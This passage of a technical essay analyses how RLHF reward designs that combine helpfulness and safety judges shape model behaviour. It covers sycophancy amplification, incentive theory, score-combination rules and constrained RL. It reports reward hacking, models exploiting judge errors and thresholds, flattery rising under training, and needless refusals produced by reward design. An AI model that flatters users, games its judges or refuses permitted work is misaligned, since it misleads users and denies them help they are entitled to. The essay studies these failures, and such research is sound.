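A trait that doesn't affect the reward stays equally common among equally rewarded answers. If 5% of them give the wrong date for the opening of the Suez Canal, 5% still do after training. But the trait can become more common overall if it tends to occur with something that a judge rewards. For example, half of the starting policy's answers might sound confident, with errors in 10% of the confident answers and only 2% of the hesitant ones. If confidence earns the same 0.2 bonus, confident answers rise from 50% to 88% of the total, and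 the overall error rate rises from 6% to 9%, even though neither judge rewards errors.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that any trait becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with *e*<sup>*r*/*b*</sup> among the starting policy's answers. Because of the exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh a lower average. For example, suppose every frank review scores 1.0, while nine in ten flattering reviews score 0.8 and the tenth scores 1.8, for an average of 0.9. With a strong penalty (*b* = 1), the odds of flattery fall by about 4%. With a weak one (*b* = 0.1), they rise to nearly 300 times their starting value, so a developer who compared only average scores would have wrongly expected flattery to decline.

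The same paper includes an experiment on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. The researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large samples made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. So the reward models discouraged sycophancy on most prompts, though judging answers to a question with a known answer is easier than judging feedback on a business plan.

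### Paying for only some of the work

So far, a quality that no judge scores has stayed the same unless it came with one that a judge does score. Economists have a reason to expect the unscored quality to decline when it competes with a scored one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of the idea feared that teachers would spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests don't measure. In the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task 1 and an unmeasured task 2. Leaving out the cost of risk, the best bonus rate for the measured task is

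$$\alpha_1 = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> are the employer's benefits from a little more effort on each task. *C*<sub>12</sub> is how much effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other, and *C*<sub>22</sub> is how quickly the cost of extra effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. If both benefits are 1 and the ratio *C*<sub>12</sub>/*C*<sub>22</sub> is 0.5, the tasks compete and the best bonus is 0.5. If the ratio is −0.5, work on one task makes the other easier, and the best bonus is 1.5 because rewarding the measured task also helps the unmeasured one.

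In their example, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not his attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. This assumes that the contractor will do some work without a bonus and that effort on the two tasks is interchangeable. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to train less on an incomplete reward and rely more on the starting policy's behavior, as DeepSeek-AI did by using preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps.

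*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract that can't list everything the employer wants. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) then proves what happens when an AI system optimises such a reward without limit.

In one model, people value several attributes, but limited resources force trade-offs among them. The system's reward depends on only some of these attributes. If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, so it wouldn't have finished optimising.

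One of their examples is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. People value the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The attributes start at 3, 4, 5 and 7, for a total value of 19, but the recommender is rewarded only for the sum of the first two. That reward is highest when revenue and engagement quality reach about 7.1 each and the others fall to zero. This doubles the reward from 7 to about 14 but lowers the total value from 19 to about 14.

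Omitted attributes can end at their minimum without disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the total value can fall below any given level if pushing the world too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable, and if some omitted attribute can become bad enough. Their result also assumes a fixed reward and a system that keeps optimising to the end.

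The theory applies more strongly to two judges when the unscored quality competes with the scored ones. Frankness about a bad business plan competes with approval, because a reply can't call the plan both excellent and hopeless. The correct date for the Suez Canal takes no more space than a wrong one, and users have no reason to prefer the wrong one, so the theory gives more reason to worry about flattery than about wrong dates. Adding a safety judge helps with the qualities it scores but doesn't change the result for qualities that neither judge scores.

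Wang and Huang apply the economic model to reward models and conclude that neglect of unscored qualities is inevitable, though they concede that a quality closely tied to a scored one suffers less. Their paper has no experiments, and one doubtful step is the claim that a judge with a single output, however sophisticated, can cover only one dimension of quality. In their own model, the true goal is also a single number that depends on every quality, so a judge that computed it would have no gap. The limit therefore comes from which qualities affect the score, not from how many scores there are.

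Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work under further assumptions. The system can hold the omitted attributes constant, or people can regularly revise the reward to include whatever currently matters most. The KL penalty is a poor substitute for holding attributes constant because it limits only the policy's total movement. In the earlier example, the rise in flattery from 5% to 28% raises the penalty by about 0.03 points and the reward by about 0.05 points, so the penalty doesn't prevent it. Revising the reward works only if someone notices what it omits.

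### Can judges generalise beyond their labels?

The best objection to the equal-scores argument is that a safety judge may respond to traits nobody labelled. Its underlying language model was trained on plenty of text about con artists, yes-men and failed businesses, so from labels about weapons and fraud the judge might learn something closer to "this hurts people" than a list of topics. The safety score would then fall when flattery puts someone's savings at risk, and that argument would no longer apply.

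There is some evidence that a judge can generalise to traits it was not trained on. Kundu and colleagues trained a judge on labels for five traits, including stated desires for power and self-preservation, and it also marked down expressions of narcissism and psychopathy with reasonable accuracy. Another judge learned from comparisons in which a language model chose the answer better for humanity. It did nearly as well on several of the traits, and beat the judge trained on helpfulness and harmlessness labels at recognising conventional harm. This broad training seemed to work on the traits only for the largest judge, with 175 billion parameters, so the generalisation may be stronger in today's models than in the smaller ones of 2023.

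A more direct test is to remove a topic from the training data and see whether the judge still recognises it. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) trained a classifier of user prompts without any examples of four risk topics. The classifier recognised three about as well as a version trained on all topics, but its accuracy on the fourth, copyright violations, fell to 62.2%. A request for a whole book chapter contains nothing alarming, which may be why labels about other dangers helped less. Flattery is probably more like copyright violations than like the other three topics.

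*ProGuard* (2025) describes a test that removed half of the harm categories from the list classifiers work with. Most classifiers had trouble recognising that an unsafe example belonged to none of the remaining categories. This is limited evidence against generalisation, since a classifier can correctly call something unsafe without knowing that its category is missing. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether 24 reward models could pick answers that suited a range of user preferences. The best model did so 49.27% of the time, but the test covered differences in what users wanted, not hidden harms.

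A judge can also generalise in a direction nobody chose. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined which one-word answers reward models score highest when asked to name the greatest thing ever. A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama favoured "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, they needed roughly 100,000 preference pairs to mitigate the difference between Gemma and Llama. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many pairs.

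The reward models in those training experiments were small, so the figure of 100,000 may not hold for larger ones. Still, how a judge scores an unlabelled trait seems to depend partly on the model it was trained from. A developer therefore can't assume that the safety judge will make up for the helpfulness judge's errors, especially when both were trained from the same model, as Llama 2's were.

A good test would start by removing every example of a trait, such as harmful flattery, from both judges' training data. Researchers would then write pairs of answers that differ only in that trait and compare the scores. They would need to repeat this with judges built on several base models, and with both ordinary and hostile prompts. A lower safety score for the flattering answers would support the reply, but the drop also has to outweigh any gain in helpfulness. For example, if the rule adds the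 helpfulness score to a weighted safety score, and flattery raises the helpfulness score by 0.2 points, the weighted safety score has to fall by more than 0.2.

The last step would be to train a policy on the combined reward and count how often it flatters. The judges may penalise the researchers' examples of flattery but miss subtler forms that the policy finds during training.

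## Rules for combining the scores when they disagree

When the two judges rank the same answers in opposite orders, the combination rule decides which answer training makes more likely. Suppose someone who has just moved into a flat asks how burglars get past front-door locks. A worried tenant might ask this, and so might a burglar. The policy writes three answers, and each judge scores them from 0 to 1:

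- Answer A is complete, with the tools and steps for each method. It scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety.
- Answer B is a safe overview that names the common methods and the locks that resist them. It scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety.
- Answer C is a bare refusal. It scores 0.1 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety.

The scores are invented, but the pattern is typical of a dual-use request. The table shows the reward each answer gets under three kinds of rule, where *h* is the helpfulness score, *s* is the safety score and *w* is the weight on safety.

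| Rule | A | B | C | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, *h* + *ws*, with *w* = 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.30 | A |
| Sum with *w* = 1 | 1.10 | 1.50 | 1.10 | B |
| Sum with *w* = 10 | 2.90 | 9.60 | 10.10 | C |
| Llama 2's switch, prompt not tagged as risky | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 | A |
| Llama 2's switch, prompt tagged as risky | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.00 | C |
| Product, *h* × *s* | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.10 | B |

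B is arguably the best answer when the user's purpose is unclear. The switch never picks it, and the sum picks it only for some weights.

### Adding the scores

B beats A when 0.6 + 0.9*w* is greater than 0.9 + 0.2*w*, or when the weight is above about 0.43. C beats B once the weight passes 5. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving safety twice the weight of helpfulness, which is within this range, because harmful content is much worse than a mediocre answer. But the range depends on the prompt. If the best available overview scored 0.7 for safety instead of 0.9, a refusal would win at any weight above about 1.7.

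The range also shrinks if the policy can't write B reliably. Suppose half of its attempts at an overview include too much detail and score only 0.2 for safety. Its attempts then average 0.55 for safety, and refusing has a higher average combined score at any weight above 1.1, because a refusal gets the same safety score every time.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) proves this tendency for a simplified version of a common training algorithm. When training adds rewards without giving any of them priority, the policy drifts toward whichever reward it can earn more reliably, regardless of where it started. The experiments combined a reward for correct answers in mathematics and programming with a reward for short ones. A small Qwen model solved 22% of problems within four tries when the rewards were simply added, and 58% when it earned credit for brevity only after satisfying the correctness reward.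 The experiments didn't include a safety reward, but a bare refusal resembles a short wrong answer because each is an easy way to earn one of two rewards.

Some developers keep the sum and add a penalty for refusing. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a reward for models that handle both images and text. The reward gives safety the dominant weight and separately penalizes refusing a harmless request. It also includes a small bonus for asking fewer clarifying questions. In earlier reward designs, a similar bonus discouraged the model from asking questions exactly when the request was risky. The refusal penalty needs prompts that someone has already marked as harmless, so it doesn't settle what to do about the locks.

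### Fitting the weights to a written policy

Mu and colleagues' Rule-Based Rewards, which OpenAI published in 2024, also use a weighted sum. The developers set the weights indirectly, by specifying which answers should rank above others and fitting the weights to produce that order.

A written policy first assigns each prompt one of three response types. The model should comply, refuse briefly, or give a "soft" refusal, for example an empathetic reply to someone who mentions self-harm. For each prompt, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four answers of known quality. A prompt that calls for a brief refusal would get a perfect refusal, two flawed ones (say, one that scolds the user) and an answer with the forbidden content. The fitting then minimises a hinge loss, which for a pair of answers is

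$$\text{loss} = \max(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{worse}} - R_{\text{better}})$$

where *R* is the total reward. The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. If the policy calls for refusing the question about locks, C has to beat A by a full point despite being 0.8 points behind on helpfulness, so the rules must give C at least 1.8 points more than A. If the policy calls for complying, the same procedure pushes the refusal down instead.

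Each response type has only about 20 weights, so a laptop can fit them in a few minutes. Roughly 300 prompts per category were enough for a low error rate. When Mu and colleagues set the weights by hand instead, the model generally refused more legitimate requests, though it was sometimes safer.

The three large models compared all started from the same helpfulness data, and the second also learned from people's rankings of answers to safety-related prompts. The first three columns show results from a human evaluation. The last column shows results on 790 unsafe prompts written by real users, graded using the rules themselves.

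| Training reward | Free of forbidden content | Legitimate requests not refused | F1 score | Free of forbidden content, unsafe prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judge alone | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| Judge with human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| Helpfulness judge plus rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the first two percentages, makes the model trained without any safety reward look nearly as good as the one trained with rules, partly because 283 of the 353 prompts in the human evaluation were harmless. On unsafe prompts alone, the rules made a large difference, but the model trained on human safety data was still the safest. Which model is better depends on how many needless refusals a developer would accept to prevent one harmful answer, and the F1 score gives a percentage point of each equal weight.

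The human-data model could probably have done better, too. Its first version refused every legitimate request in the test, because only a third of the training examples for such requests included a refusal marked as bad. Mu and colleagues fixed this by adding more examples of refusals marked as bad, but they may not have found the best mixture.

The rules depend on sorting prompts correctly before anything is scored. Automatic labels matched human ones for 85% of prompts labelled "comply", 90% of those labelled for a brief refusal and 96% of those labelled for a soft refusal. If the human labels were right, about one in seven prompts that the system treated as safe to answer belonged in another group.

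*Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes a later reward in the same style, with scores set by hand. On sensitive prompts, an answer gets 0.5 points for being safe and 1.0 for complying. If these were added together, an unsafe answer that complies, like A, would score 1.0, and a safe refusal, like C, would score only 0.5. A safe answer that complies, like B, would score highest, at 1.5, but a policy that hadn't yet learned to write one would get more reward for A than for C.

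### Llama 2's switch

Meta's rule for Llama 2, from 2023, uses one score at a time. The developers tagged prompts that might lead to unsafe answers. The reward for an answer is

$$R = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the prompt is tagged or } s < 0.15 \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On a tagged prompt, only the safety score counts, so the bare refusal wins. On an untagged prompt, only the helpfulness score counts if the safety score is at least 0.15, so the complete answer, with a safety score of 0.2, wins. The tag, which someone chose before the model wrote anything, therefore decides which answer to the question about locks wins.

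The threshold also creates a jump. Take an answer to an untagged prompt with a helpfulness score of 0.9, and improve its safety slightly:

| Safety score | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.149 | 0.149 |
| 0.151 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 |

An increase of 0.002 that takes the safety score past the threshold raises the reward by about 0.75, and further increases in the safety score add nothing. Touvron and colleagues converted the chosen score to log-odds and standardised it before training, to keep training stable and balance the reward against the KL penalty. The jump remains after the conversion, from about −1.7 to 2.2 in log-odds before standardisation. Training therefore rewards the policy for getting just past the threshold, where the safety judge's errors matter most.

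On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that the 0.15 threshold flagged were unsafe (a precision of 0.89), and it caught 55% of all unsafe answers (a recall of 0.55). The other 45% scored above 0.15, and on an untagged prompt they would earn their full helpfulness score.

These figures come from prompts that annotators wrote to provoke bad behaviour, and precision would be worse on ordinary ones. If the test set had the same mix of safe and unsafe answers as Meta's safety data, about 44% of its answers were unsafe, and the threshold wrongly flagged about 5% of the safe ones. Among 10,000 answers to untagged prompts, of which only 100 are unsafe, the threshold would catch 55 of the unsafe answers and, at the same error rate, wrongly flag about 530 safe ones. The error rate is probably lower for questions about recipes and homework, but most of the flagged answers could still be harmless.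 Each flagged answer would get a score below 0.15 instead of its helpfulness score.

When Touvron and colleagues increased the amount of safety data in an experiment, the refusal rate on the 210 harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 15% to 27%. They didn't vary the combination rule, so the results can't show how many refusals the switch caused. But a developer might mistakenly tag a harmless prompt because it contains alarming words, and the switch would then reward the safest answer, even if it was useless.

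Later developers have been more cautious about safety-only rewards. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) warns that a reward based only on a safety classifier risks degrading the model, and adds terms for helpfulness and for avoiding refusals.

Some recent work still chooses the reward by type of prompt. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) scores responses to harmful prompts for safety and responses to harmless ones for helpfulness, and reports a better trade-off between safety and refusals than with one general judge for both. The harmless set deliberately included ambiguous prompts, which may have taught the model that alarming words don't always call for a refusal.

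*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler switch that needs only a label for whether each prompt is harmful. On a harmful prompt, the model earns a reward for refusing. On a harmless one, it loses points for refusing and gains points if its answer is more helpful than the average of several attempts. The paper reports fewer harmful answers and fewer needless refusals in under 200 training steps. But the only check on safety is whether the answer matches a list of refusal phrases. If someone labels the question about locks as harmful, A and B earn the same reward, even though one gives instructions for burglars and the other gives advice on buying a lock.

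### OpenAI's safe-completions: multiplying the scores

OpenAI developed its method for GPT-5, released in August 2025, because models relied too much on how a request was worded. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two requests for the same technical details about setting off a firework charge from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 answered the neutrally worded request in full and flatly refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. GPT-5 declined to give the details even for the neutral wording, but pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier.

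The new reward is *h* × *s*. The safety score *s* is 1 for a perfectly compliant answer, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for minor violations. Under multiplication, extra helpfulness adds less reward when an answer is less safe. If helpfulness rises by 0.1, the reward rises by 0.02 for A, whose safety score is 0.2, and by 0.09 for B, whose safety score is 0.9. Under a sum, both rewards would rise by 0.1.

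Product rules can also be written as sums, since log(*hs*) = log *h* + log *s*. On this log scale, raising safety from 0.2 to 0.9 adds about 1.5 to the total, while raising it from 0.9 to 1.0 adds only about 0.1. A severe weakness on either score therefore lowers the total much more than a small one does, which is why B wins. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) used a related approach, transforming the helpfulness and harmlessness scores before adding them so that the total acted like a logical "and".

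The product still has a weight, which OpenAI set to one. A more general rule is *h* × *s<sup>w</sup>*, and B wins for any *w* between about 0.27 and 17. That range is much wider than the sum's, so the choice of weight matters less, at least for these three answers.

A hard safety threshold would also stop helpfulness from making up for danger, but would bring back the jump. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares multiplying with using a threshold for a reward that discourages long answers. The two are equivalent when the main score is either 0 or 1. With continuous scores, the threshold versions did worse and produced overly short answers.

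Real scores from Llama 2's judges are a rough check on the invented ones. Touvron and colleagues asked versions of their model for "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. One version made an insulting joke about age and added a caution (0.66 for helpfulness, 0.18 for safety). Another declined to be offensive but offered mild jokes (0.48 and 0.91), and a third refused (0.41 and 0.94). The switch would select the insult if the prompt was untagged and the refusal if it was tagged. The product and an equally weighted sum both select the mild jokes, whose product is 0.44, against 0.39 for the refusal and 0.12 for the insult.

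However, the product can't correct a judge that is too strict. The same judges scored an explanation of how Ponzi schemes work at 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. The explanation described the steps in general terms and noted that the schemes are illegal, as an encyclopedia would. The product of its scores is 0.21, so a refusal that scored 0.95 for safety would beat it with a helpfulness score of just 0.22.

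### Credit for a useful refusal

OpenAI also changed the helpfulness judge so that an answer can earn a high score either directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal clearly and offering good alternatives. A reply that declines to explain how to defeat a lock but tells the tenant what to ask a locksmith might score 0.5 for helpfulness and 1.0 for safety. Its reward would be 0.5, close to B's 0.54 and five times the bare refusal's.

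This could matter as much as the multiplication. If the scores were added with a weight of 1, the useful refusal would get 1.5, the same as B. OpenAI also changed the examples that the model imitates before reinforcement learning, and rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The old policy depended on whether a prompt sought instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one depends on whether the answer would make wrongdoing materially easier. A broad overview of how car thieves work is therefore acceptable, but a detailed method isn't. If the user states an intention to do harm, the model should refuse even the overview.

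Yuan and colleagues mainly compared two models trained the same way except for the safety method, which was refusals for one and safe-completions for the other. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. They took about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations and sampled four answers per prompt from each model. A language model graded the answers as safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4.

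| User's apparent intent | Controlled comparison: safety | Controlled comparison: helpfulness of safe answers | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Similar | Slightly higher | Safer and more helpful |
| Unclear (dual-use) | Higher | Slightly higher | Safety up 9 percentage points, also more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar | Up by more than 1 point | Safety up 10 percentage points, also more helpful |

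The improvement on dual-use prompts in the controlled comparison is the strongest evidence for the method, because wording matters most on those prompts and the two models should differ only in their safety training. But it supports the method as a whole, and without a version that adds the scores and keeps everything else the same, it's impossible to tell how much multiplying them contributed.

The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts is easier to misread, because a model could gain a full point on the 4-point scale just by refusing more informatively. A bare refusal scores 1, and one that educates the user about safety scores 2. Safety also fell slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less serious, because unsafe answers from the new method were generally milder. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7%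 of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Human reviewers mostly agreed with the automatic grades. On 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, they rated 90% of the answers from the controlled safe-completion model as safe, compared with 87% from the refusal model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal model's answer more helpful in 30%.

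### What happens if the category is wrong

OpenAI's safety judge scores an answer against the written rules for the category assigned to the prompt, such as privacy, erotic content or illegal activity. Suppose the question about locks mentions the user's new address, and the system files it under privacy. Answer A contains no personal information, so it could get a safety score of 1.0. Its reward would then rise from 0.18 to 0.90, well above B's, and training would push the policy toward giving burglary instructions. Changing the combination rule wouldn't help, because neither score would reflect the danger.

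The opposite mistake matters less here than under Llama 2's switch. If the system labels a harmless question about cake as illegal activity, a good recipe still breaks no rules and keeps its high safety score. Under the switch, the same mistake would remove the reward for giving the recipe.

The evaluation could share the error, because the automatic safety grader also used the rules for the prompt's category. An answer that was dangerous for some other reason might pass in both training and testing. The human reviewers are a useful check, since they never saw OpenAI's policy and judged whether an answer might enable harm. But all of their prompts concerned illegal behaviour, so they would have missed many mistakes in the other categories.

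### Leaving conflicted answers out

Instead of choosing a side, training can skip the answers on which the judges disagree. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD2PO*, build on algorithms that write a group of answers to one prompt and compare them with each other. An algorithm called GRPO adds the rewards first and then measures how far each total is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. A later version, GDPO, standardises each reward separately and then adds the results. For the three answers about locks, GDPO gives roughly:

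| Answer | Helpfulness, standardised | Safety, standardised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.11 | −1.40 | −0.29 |
| B | +0.20 | +0.56 | +0.76 |
| C | −1.31 | +0.84 | −0.47 |

GD2PO drops any answer whose standardised scores have opposite signs. A is above average for helpfulness but below average for safety, and C is the reverse, so only B remains. It also scales the prompt's influence on training by the share of answers it keeps, here one in three. A less strict version measures how much each answer's scores cancel out and drops only the answers where they cancel most. At the threshold of 0.8 used for the helpfulness and safety experiments, it would also keep only B.

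The filter works well when the policy already writes some answers like B. If the group contains only full answers and bare refusals, the filter drops them all and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. GDPO would do no better with equal weights, because the two standardised scores cancel exactly. Boundary conflicts are most severe on these prompts, and this is where a developer most needs the policy to learn responses between these extremes.

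Liu and colleagues tested the method on two small models and averaged the helpfulness and harmlessness scores over three test sets. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 5.43 with GRPO, 5.60 with GDPO and 5.70 with the strict version of GD2PO, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 5.76, 5.76 and 5.81. The strict version beat GDPO on both qualities in every test set, so it wasn't trading one for the other. But the judges that scored the tests also supplied the training rewards. The policies learned to satisfy those judges better, which could include exploiting their mistakes.

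### What the rules assume about the scales

Summing the scores assumes that a point of helpfulness and a point of safety are comparable. Adding 100 to every safety score doesn't change how the answers rank, but multiplying every safety score by 10 has the same effect as raising the safety weight from 1 to 10. Judges trained on preference pairs do share a unit of a kind. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 1 on either scale means that about 73% of annotators would choose the higher-scoring answer. But the gap measures how much people agree, not how much the difference matters. If nearly everyone agreed that one answer was slightly safer, the gap would be large even if the risk was trivial.

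Multiplying the scores gives a result that depends on where each scale has its zero. Suppose a lenient safety judge squeezes the original scores into the range from 0.6 to 1. A's safety score becomes 0.68 and B's becomes 0.96. B is still rated safer, but A now has the higher product, 0.61 to 0.58. Negative scores are worse, since an answer that scores −2 on both scales gets a reward of +4. Scores from judges trained only on preference pairs have no meaningful zero, so a developer has to supply one before multiplying them, as OpenAI did by defining what counts as a severe violation.

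Llama 2's switch needs a meaningful threshold, and it also puts both scores on one scale without adjusting either. Suppose an untagged prompt gets a dangerous answer with a safety score of 0.14, which is below the threshold, so its reward is 0.14. A bare refusal passes the threshold, so its reward is its helpfulness score, 0.10. The dangerous answer would get the higher reward even though it was correctly flagged as unsafe.

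Standardising each score within a group avoids problems with units and zeros, but it gives a small spread of scores the same weight as a large one. Suppose the question is about baking bread and the three answers are all safe, with safety scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00, while their helpfulness scores are still 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Standardising makes the tiny difference in safety count about as much as the large difference in helpfulness. GDPO gives the complete answer a total of about −0.11 and the refusal about −0.09, so training discourages the complete, harmless answer slightly more than the refusal. GD2PO's strict filter drops both and reinforces only the vaguer answer in between.

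## Treating harmlessness as a constraint

A developer who adds the helpfulness and harmlessness scores together has to choose the weight on harmlessness before training, without knowing how much harm that weight will allow. In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer instead sets a limit on harm, and training adjusts the weight until the policy stays within that limit.

### Maximising reward under a limit

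The framework behind this is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step of an ordinary Markov decision process, the system is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit. A policy is feasible if each expected total cost stays within its limit, and the aim is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected total reward. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is a common reference for the theory.

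In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to cross a grid by one of two bridges. The agent gained 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 1 for every step, and the shortest route used a bridge marked unsafe. The researchers required the agent to avoid that bridge with 99% probability, so they didn't have to guess how many points to subtract for crossing it. The agent learned to take the longer route.

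For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next word or part of a word. The reward and cost arrive only at the end, when the two judges score the finished answer. In Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues wrote the problem as

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

where *R* is the helpfulness score of answer *y* to prompt *x*, *C* is the cost model's score, and 𝔼 is the average over prompts and answers. The margin *d* makes the limit stricter. Dai and colleagues used 0 in the first of three training rounds and 3 in the other two, so in those rounds the average cost had to be −3 or lower.

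A limit at zero makes sense only if zero means something, and the safe-or-unsafe labels give it a meaning. Each label works like a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of 0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a real answer is more harmful than the imaginary one is

$$P(y \succ y_0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-C(x,y)}}$$

A cost of 2 therefore means an 88% chance that an annotator would call the answer unsafe, and a cost of −2 means a 12% chance. Nobody has to write the imaginary answer, because only its score appears in the formula.

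### How training finds the weight

Dai and colleagues turned the constrained problem into one without a constraint by using a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which acts as the weight on harm:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \left[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\right]$$

θ stands for the policy's parameters, *J<sub>R</sub>* for the average reward and *J<sub>C</sub>* for the average cost plus *d*. If the policy exceeds the limit, *J<sub>C</sub>* is positive, and a larger λ penalizes the violation more. If the policy is within the limit, a smaller λ gives helpfulness more influence.

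Training alternates between two updates. In the first, the policy writes answers, the judges score them for helpfulness and harm, and the learning algorithm trains the policy on the helpfulness score minus λ times the harm score. It divides the result by 1 + λ so that a large λ doesn't produce oversized updates. When λ is 1, the two scores have equal weight, and when λ is 3, the harm score has three quarters of the weight.

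The second update changes the multiplier:

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\, \lambda\, J_C$$

In the third round, λ started at 1, the step size α was 0.04 and *d* was 3. If the average cost was 5 at that point, *J<sub>C</sub>* would be 8 and λ would rise to about 1.38. If the average cost was −8, *J<sub>C</sub>* would be −5 and λ would fall to about 0.82. The same λ applies to every prompt, harmless or dangerous.

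### Results from 2023

Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, which was small even for 2023. Before the second and third rounds of training, researchers attacked the latest version and added to the training data the prompts that exposed new weaknesses. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human evaluators and GPT-4 also both found the final model's answers more helpful.

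For comparison, they trained models with seven fixed weights on the cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness at the expense of safety, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but still did worse than the moving weight on both qualities, with GPT-4 as the evaluator.

The evaluation measured only helpfulness and harm. GPT-4's instructions for grading harmlessness listed the same 14 categories that defined the safety labels, so a harm missing from the training labels was also missing from the test. The instructions for helpfulness did include accuracy, which could catch a wrong date for the Suez Canal. But GPT-4 also had to check that the answer would "engage the user effectively and pleasantly", which a reply can do well by calling a business plan genius.

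### Harmful answers behind a safe average

Because the limit applies to the average, very safe answers can make up for harmful ones. Suppose a policy writes 90 answers with a cost of −2 and 10 with a cost of 15. The average is −0.3, so the policy meets the limit at *d* = 0 even though a tenth of its answers are harmful. A margin of 0.5 would catch this, but the policy could then satisfy the stricter limit by making its safe answers even safer:

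| Cost of the 90 safe answers | Cost of the 10 harmful answers | Average | Meets *d* = 0 | Meets *d* = 0.5 | Meets *d* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 15 | −0.3 | Yes | No | No |
| −3 | 15 | −1.2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| −5 | 15 | −3.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lowering the cost of an already safe answer from −2 to −5 achieves little. By the formula above, it reduces the chance that an annotator would object from 12% to under 1%. The policy might do this by adding warnings to recipes, which would make the recipes worse and leave the ten harmful answers unchanged.

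Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured this effect, which they call "safety compensation", in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They used Safe RLHF to train a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Its average cost was −6.92, well within even the stricter limit that Dai and colleagues had used, but 23% of its answers had a cost above zero. In another experiment, they started from a model that met the limit on average cost even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under that limit didn't make the model safer, presumably because it already met the limit.

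### Penalising only the harmful answers

Peng and colleagues' remedy is to stop giving credit for costs below zero. Their method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), replaces the cost with max(*C*, 0), so the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y),\, 0)\right]$$

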